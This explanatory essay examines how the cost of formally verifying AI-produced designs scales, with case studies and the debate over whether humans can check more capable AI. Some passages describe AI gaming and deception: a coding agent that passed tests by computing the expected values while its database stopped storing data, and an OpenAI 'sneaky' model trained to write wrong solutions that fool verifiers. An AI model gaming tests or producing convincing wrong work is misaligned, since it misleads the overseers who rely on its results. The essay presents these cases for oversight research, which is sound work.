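The gap between SemML 2.0 and GPT-5.5 may be partly due to different test conditions. In the test by Křetínský and colleagues, which had a shorter time limit than the competition, ltlsynt solved 84 fewer problems than in the table. Even so, GPT-5.5 did remarkably well on a task with such a hard worst case. It solved only 123 problems with its reasoning switched off.

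Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) had found in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* that the older GPT-5 solved 229 problems, against 396 for ltlsynt. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, a limited reasoning budget and no counterexamples. Egolf and colleagues used only the 433 problems known to be realizable. Schmitt and colleagues list the result as 229 of 1,586, so their comparison exaggerates the progress since then.

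Egolf and colleagues also model-checked ltlsynt's 396 circuits, which should be correct by construction. The check timed out after ten minutes on 42 of them, although ltlsynt had generated each of those in about five minutes or less. Checking took longer than synthesis for these 42 circuits, even though it is easier in the worst case.

Language models can also write the kind of general rule that the AMBA tool couldn't. Schmitt and colleagues asked for designs that work for any number of clients, and the models succeeded on roughly 35 to 38 of 57 problems. No general algorithm can verify such designs for every number of clients, so the researchers checked individual numbers up to the largest in the competition. A design that passed might still fail with more clients than they checked.

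### Fiat Cryptography

Synthesis has worked much better for a narrower task, generating the arithmetic code used in encryption. To set up an encrypted connection, a browser multiplies numbers of about 255 bits and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, such as 2^255 − 19. Processors mostly work on 64 bits at a time, so the program splits each number into pieces and carries between them. Experts used to write this code by hand for each prime and type of processor. A mistake in a carry might affect so few inputs that tests would almost never find it.

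The code avoids slow division with a shortcut that also works for small numbers. Dividing 100 by 97 leaves 3, so replacing each hundred in a number with 3 doesn't change its remainder on division by 97. For example, 45 × 67 = 3,015 is 30 hundreds and 15, which becomes 30 × 3 + 15 = 105. This is one hundred and 5, which becomes 3 + 5 = 8, the remainder. In the same way, 2^255 leaves 19 on division by 2^255 − 19, so the code can replace each 2^255 with 19.

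Fiat Cryptography, a project that began at MIT, proved a general version of this arithmetic correct in Rocq once, for a family of primes. To produce code, its software fills in one prime and word size, simplifies the result and confirms that no intermediate value is too large for the processor. The general proof also applies to the generated code. In 2019 the researchers reported that they had generated code for about 80 primes, and Google had already adopted some of it in the cryptographic library that Chrome uses. The generated code ran about as fast as the best handwritten C.

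People did the difficult proof work once, so each further prime takes little more than computing time. This was possible because each function takes numbers and returns a number, with no opponent's moves to plan for, and its specification fits on one line.

### Refinement on the Paris metro

Engineers can also build a correct system by stepwise refinement, starting with a very abstract model and adding detail in small steps, each with a refinement proof like those for seL4. The seL4 team had to connect its specification to handwritten C code, but in the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial developed, engineers refine the model until software can translate it directly into a program.

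Suppose the rear of a train is 730 metres along a line. The first model requires the next train to stop before that point. The second divides the line into 100-metre blocks and stops the next train at 700 metres, where the occupied block begins. Engineers justify this step by proving that a block never begins beyond the rear of a train inside it. Another step might store the blocks in a table and search it with a loop, and engineers would then have to prove that the loop finds the right block.

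Matra Transport used the B method for the safety-critical software of Paris metro line 14, which opened without drivers in 1998. A later project used it for a driverless shuttle at Roissy airport. Abrial published figures for both:

| | Metro line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of generated Ada code | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Statements to prove | 27,800 | 43,610 |
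| Share that needed a person | 8.1 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Human work on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

The number of statements to prove grew slightly more slowly than the code, and the human proof work fell even though the second program was nearly twice as large. This is much better than the square law from seL4 would predict, but two similar railway systems can't establish a general rule, and the second project could build on the first. The proof figures also exclude the work of writing the models, which were longer than the programs generated from them.

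### What happens to the five costs

Building a system correctly does not remove most of the cost of verification:

| Cost | Effect of synthesis |
|---|---|
| Writing the specification | remains, and often grows |
| Modelling the world | remains, as assumptions about the environment |
| Finding a proof | moves into the search for a design, or to whoever proves the generator correct |
| Checking the proof | disappears only if users trust the generator |
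| Verifying again after changes | becomes running the generator again |

In *Singapore Consensus*, Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish verification from validation, which means checking whether a system is the one people needed. Synthesis handles verification, but Bloem and colleagues concede that somebody still has to validate the specification. The specification may have to be more complete than one for checking a human design, because a synthesis tool can't use common sense to fill in what the engineer left out. The AMBA standard, for example, doesn't require the arbiter to be fair. Without the fairness guarantee that Bloem and colleagues added, a generated arbiter could have ignored every request.

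Synthesis does make some of these errors easier to notice. In the AMBA project, mistakes usually made the specification unrealizable or produced an arbiter that behaved absurdly, though finding the cause was hard. Errors are harder to notice when AI writes the specification and nobody knows what the result should look like. When Gemini 3.1 Pro translated English descriptions into formal specifications and then generated circuits from them, about 34 of 57 circuits met the model's own specification, but only about 26 of those also met the specification the researchers knew to be correct.

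The saving on proof checking is also smaller than it sounds, because a synthesis tool is a large program with bugs of its own. The developers of SemML, for example, wrote a separate model checker to test its output. The saving is more plausible for Fiat Cryptography, whose generator comes with a proof. After a change, engineers can rerun a generator instead of repairing old proofs, though for the AMBA arbiter with twelve masters this would take another 21 hours of computing.

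When an AI system writes code and a proof together, the work required is closer to checking than to synthesis, although the user still supplies a specification and receives a correct program, as in synthesis. The way GPT-5.5 writes a circuit doesn't guarantee that the circuit is correct, and 75 of its 1,467 solutions passed only after the model checker had rejected an earlier attempt. Somebody has to run that check for every output, and the amount of computation it takes depends on the output's structure.

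Such a system can still change the design when the proof is difficult, as synthesis and producers of proof-carrying code can, whereas the agents that verified xv6 had to work with a kernel people had already written.

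## How the costs compare as proposers grow more capable

The nine cases differ in what grew, how fast the cost of checking rose with it, and who paid:

| Case | What grew | How the cost grew | Largest cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and protocols | components | states multiply, to 10^20 for ten warehouse robots | searching the states, plus labour on specifications | the company that owned the design |
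| seL4 kernel | definitions in a statement | proof length rose with the square | proof search, most of 11 person-years | largely the Australian government |
| ACAS Xu networks | range of inputs | a range ten times as wide took 2,400 times as long | proof search | research groups |
| Outputs with proofs | length of the proof | checking rose in proportion, but one proof reached 200 terabytes | proof search | the producer |
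| 123 libraries | size of the program | unmeasured; 239 proofs took 180 million lines | proof search | Anthropic and Theorem |
| Signal | specification and machine model | reading rises in proportion, here 26,000 lines | specification and machine model | Google DeepMind and Google |
| Physical world models | variables | 100-fold for each variable on a fine grid | world model | ARIA, with British public money |
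| Backup controllers | vehicles | pairs rose with the square, to 105 for 15 aircraft | designing the backup and modelling the machine | research groups, and DARPA for the helicopter |
| Synthesis | devices on a bus | from seconds for two to 21 hours for twelve | searching for a design | research groups, and Matra Transport for the metro |

The rows measure different things, such as states, hours and lines of proof, so no single curve fits them all. In six of the cases, most of the work was searching for bad states, a proof or a design, and AI systems and better tools have made that take much less effort. For Signal, the physical models and the backup controllers, people mainly had to define secrecy, describe how a machine behaves or devise a fallback, and the effort needed for that has fallen less.

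Nearly all of the payers owned the design or funded research on it, so they could choose which parts to verify and which properties to prove. None was a regulator checking someone else's system. A government that had to check whatever an AI company submitted couldn't make those choices, so these figures may understate what it would pay.

### What kept growth cheap

The clearest evidence concerns modular structure, because two of the comparisons change the structure and keep the property the same. The first is a calculation about an invented warehouse, where each extra robot multiplies the number of states by 100 if any robot can affect any other, but adds only about 10,200 states if a central program grants the positions. In the second, Theorem measured the same effect when its agents translated a textbook. Each extra dependency cut the agents' success rate to about a third, until the engineers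 gave them the earlier statements already proved.

Weaker properties also take less work to verify. Astrée needed 80 minutes to rule out run-time errors in a program much larger than seL4, but that program also had a simpler structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verifying a weaker property.

A problem's size is a poor guide to whether it has a short certificate. In the Pythagorean triples problem, adding one more number increased the certificate from less than a kilobyte to almost 200 terabytes.

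The difficulty of verification depends more on how a system's variables interact than on whether they represent physical quantities, such as temperatures, or discrete ones, such as bits. Researchers have analysed linear systems with up to a billion variables, while the standard nonlinear problems have about a dozen. Physical systems do require one step that programs mostly avoid, which is showing by measurement that the model fits the world.

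Whether engineers designed a system to be checked used to matter a great deal, but it may matter less now, at least for software. AI agents verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days, even though nobody had designed it for verification. One small kernel is weak evidence, though, and design still seems to matter for neural networks, because the ones that are easy to verify are usually the ones researchers trained for it.

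A capable proposer could supply some of these advantages on request by dividing its design into modules, staying within the situations that the checker's world model covers, and attaching a certificate. But people would still have to decide which property to demand and judge whether the world model is accurate. They could ask the proposer about both, but then they would be trusting the system they are trying to verify.

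### Whether people can check a more capable system

Researchers were already arguing in 2022 about whether checking can work at all once the proposer is much more capable than the people checking it. The best-known argument that it can't comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argues that people can't tell from such a system's plan whether the consequences will be good, because the system considers options they don't think of and its outputs take effect through a world they only partly understand. If people could foresee every effect, he argues, the system would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain.

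He applies this to "pivotal acts", drastic actions that would stop anybody from building an AI that destroys the world. In his view, no plan is both powerful enough to do this and simple enough for people to check before carrying it out.

His best illustration is an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could see the complete design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they didn't know.

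Yudkowsky is mainly describing people who read a plan and try to imagine what will happen. A gatekeeper with a formal world model instead checks the plan against that model. Suppose a thirteenth-century court forbids any device that could chill a room below 10 degrees. If the gatekeeper's model assumes that metal pipes can't cool air, it will approve the air conditioner and the room may get too cold. If the model allows that the air near an unfamiliar machine could be any temperature, the gatekeeper will reject the design, which keeps the court safe but leaves it hot.

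So a check can still be safe when the model's builders are ignorant of some things, provided that the model allows for everything they don't know. That is hard. In the grid battery example, nobody thought of the gas, so nobody wrote a requirement about it. Ammann accepts part of Yudkowsky's argument when she excludes systems that could discover and exploit new physics by computation alone.

The backup controllers weaken his argument in a different way, because checking that a van can still brake is far easier than foreseeing everything its planner will do. But gatekeepers may reject the plans that would have been most useful, as the cautious court did when it went without air conditioning. This is close to what Yudkowsky claims about pivotal acts.

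John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, disputed the more general belief that checking is easier than producing. People often take this belief from the theory of NP problems, but NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The theory therefore supports only the narrower claim that checking is easier than producing when checking is already easy.

Wentworth's counterexample was a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a single line that prints a word, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it stops. Similarly, a computer can instantly multiply two large primes, but no known method can quickly confirm that a large number has exactly two prime factors unless somebody supplies them.

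Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, takes the opposite view. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives this as a summary of practical experience and doesn't argue for it at length. He replied to Wentworth that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If the reviewer can't tell whether a submitted program stops, they can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

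A theorem supports part of Christiano's position. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares finding true statements about a program with checking supplied ones. If there are finitely many candidates, such as "x is negative", "x is zero" and "x is positive", the two problems are equivalent, because a tool can find an answer by checking each candidate. If there are infinitely many, such as all the possible ranges for x, finding is strictly harder. However, the theorem covers statements about a given program, while Wentworth's example is about writing the program.

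### Producing and checking in the nine cases

Four of the cases include times for both producing and checking:

| Output | Producing | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for a packet filter | 5–10 seconds | about 1–2 milliseconds |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 11 days, dozens of agents | hours on one large machine |
| Proof about Pythagorean triples | 35,000 processor hours | 16,000 processor hours |
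| 42 synthesised circuits | about five minutes or less each | unfinished after ten minutes each |

At one extreme, producing a result took several thousand times as much work as checking it; at the other, it took less work than checking. Checking took the least work when the producer wrote out every step of a short proof. The circuits came without proofs, so the model checker had to do the search itself.

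Christiano's remedy of sending work back has also worked well where the proposer could change its output, as with the packet filters and GPT-5.5's circuits. But a hospital that needs a treatment plan within minutes can't keep sending it back.

Sending work back can also be dangerous if the check is only statistical, because each new attempt is another chance for an unsafe output to pass. Christiano's remedy therefore works best when the check is sound.

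Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about hidden flaws. Christiano conceded that it is hard to tell whether a program is secure, but said it is usually easy to confirm a specific vulnerability once somebody points it out. AI systems could therefore search for flaws and people could confirm them. Wentworth replied that if some flaws are too subtle for people to confirm, people wouldn't notice them either, so the scarcity of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano answered that researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred, and can settle an argument about a vulnerability by attacking the program.

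Software bugs support Christiano on this point. A 156-byte file was enough to demonstrate the overflow in Lean's runtime, and anybody could confirm it by running the program. But confirming a thousand bugs doesn't show that none remain. Showing that is the coNP side of the problem, and it can require an enormous proof. It is also hard to see how people could confirm a flaw in a power grid plan by trying the plan out.

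Wentworth and Christiano are each right about a different situation. Wentworth compares writing an easy example with judging an arbitrary one, while Christiano assumes that the checker can refuse anything unclear. The practical question is how much useful work such a checker would accept. The nine cases provide little evidence on this because most began with something people already wanted to verify.

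### Training proposers to be checkable

Developers can get more useful work from a proposer by training it to produce outputs that others can check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its written solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging them.

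The researchers then trained three models together. A "helpful" model tried to write correct solutions that a smaller verifier would accept, a "sneaky" model tried to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. Over several rounds, people also got better at judging the helpful model's solutions, although the training used no human judgements. However, training the model to be checkable improved its accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone.

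Checking can take much less work when a short certificate exists. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 84 and 60, the answer is 12 and the proof consists of the numbers 3 and −4. A checker confirms that 12 divides both numbers and that 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide 12, so no common divisor is larger than 12. After training on worked steps, the model could prove about 96 percent of its answers and lost only around one percentage point of accuracy.

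These are small systems on narrow tasks, so none of the percentages carries over to current AI models. The results suggest that the loss depends on what the checker requires. A certificate for a divisor requires only two extra numbers alongside an answer the model would have given anyway, whereas the robustness training that reduced the accuracy of Kaulen's image networks so much changes the whole network. Written solutions that people find convincing are weaker evidence than a formal proof, since the sneaky model got better at fooling people too.

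### A rewrite checked without proofs

Most AI-written software still has no formal proof, and in one 2026 case checking the code took much longer than writing it. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the interface through which customers and its own apps reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core part in about a week. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026), getting the code ready for customers took months of testing and human review. The finished version uses about 70 percent less processor time per request than the Python one it replaced.

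The existing tests were not enough to show whether the two versions behaved alike, because users rely on quirks that nobody tested. For instance, a customer's program might depend on the order of the fields in a reply. Anthropic therefore used the old API as the standard, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences.

There may be many rare quirks, and they take a lot of traffic to find. If one request in a million triggers a particular difference between the two versions, a test of 10,000 requests has a 99 percent chance of missing it. Comparing both versions on three million real requests would have about a 95 percent chance of showing it.

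Another migration went much faster. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) reports that Claude ported a JavaScript tool of about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Bun already had a large test suite in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could be run on both versions. The two projects differ in other ways, but the existing test suite probably explains much of the difference in time.

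Tests also need checking. In its guide to large migrations, Anthropic advises engineers to have adversarial agents look for rewritten tests that are less strict than the originals, and to run the suite on deliberately broken code to confirm that the tests fail. DeepMind's researchers tested their Signal specifications in a similar way by reintroducing two old vulnerabilities.

Without such precautions, a program can pass its tests and still fail completely. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed the tests, but the database had stopped storing data. The test values followed a pattern, so the new program calculated each one when the test requested it. Nobody had specified that the database must store what users give it, and the test data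 didn't resemble real data. Stoica and his colleagues call the first problem the requirement gap and the second the model gap. They correspond to errors in the specification and in the world model, which a formal proof would not have corrected.

A proof that the Python and Rust versions were equivalent would have covered rare requests as well as common ones. But it would have required a formal description of Python and of everything else the old API relied on, and people would still have had to decide which differences mattered to customers.

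### The growth condition with measured rates

If the work of verification scales as size to the power a, its total cost changes by a factor of g^a/d each year, where g is the factor by which size grows and d is the factor by which the price of work falls. The total cost therefore rises when g^a is greater than d. Nobody has measured either rate for verification, but published figures about AI can illustrate this condition.

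For g, we can use the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR measures. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that relates this time to an AI agent's chance of success. The horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a growth factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, per year.

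For d, Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The table combines that figure with three rates of growth in task length:

| Task length doubles every | Growth per year | Total cost after a year if a = 1 | Total cost after a year if a = 2 | Break-even a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
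| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 0.25 | 0.83 | 2.16 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 0.62 | 4.9 | 1.23 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 0.78 | 7.8 | 1.11 |

At the current rate, the total cost falls by 22 percent a year if work is proportional to task length. If work grows with the square of task length, the total rises almost eightfold in a year and nearly 480-fold in three. The break-even exponent is only 1.11, so even slight interference between parts would make costs rise.

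The answer also depends on which measurement of g one uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months in its original data for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate even quadratic work would get cheaper. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, cites METR's early suggestion, based on only six data points, that the doubling time had dropped to three to five months in 2024. The commentary predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

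All this is best treated as an illustration, partly because a time horizon measures how long people need for a task, which is a poor guide to the size of the specification. An engineer may spend a week finding a fault and then change one line, with no new specification, while a secure messaging protocol needed about 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on its choice of tasks. In January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

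An agent also fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. If somebody has to check every attempt, each accepted result requires two checks on average, before counting any repairs.

A different problem with Epoch AI's figure is that it tracks the price of a fixed level of performance. The price of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions, for example, fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. But verifying ever larger systems may require the newest and most expensive models, and proofs involve many failed attempts that a question-and-answer test doesn't include. The SymCrypt project gives more direct evidence, but Ho and colleagues declined to turn its times into a rate.

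The two rates also aren't independent of a. The same progress that produces larger outputs also produces better provers, and a better prover may find a way to lower the exponent by splitting a problem.

Neither rate describes the work that people still do. A computer can score most of METR's tasks, and models are weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what a system ought to do is probably more like these tasks than like writing proofs.

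Suppose that proof work makes up 99 percent of the total cost and human review the other 1 percent, and that both grow in proportion to task length. Proof work gets cheaper at Epoch AI's rate, while review gets no cheaper. At the current rates, the total would fall to 87 percent of its starting level after one year but reach 161 percent after two, when review would account for almost two thirds of it. The amount of review would stay constant only if people reused old specifications or settled for weaker properties enough to cut the new specification needed per hour of task by about 90 percent each year.
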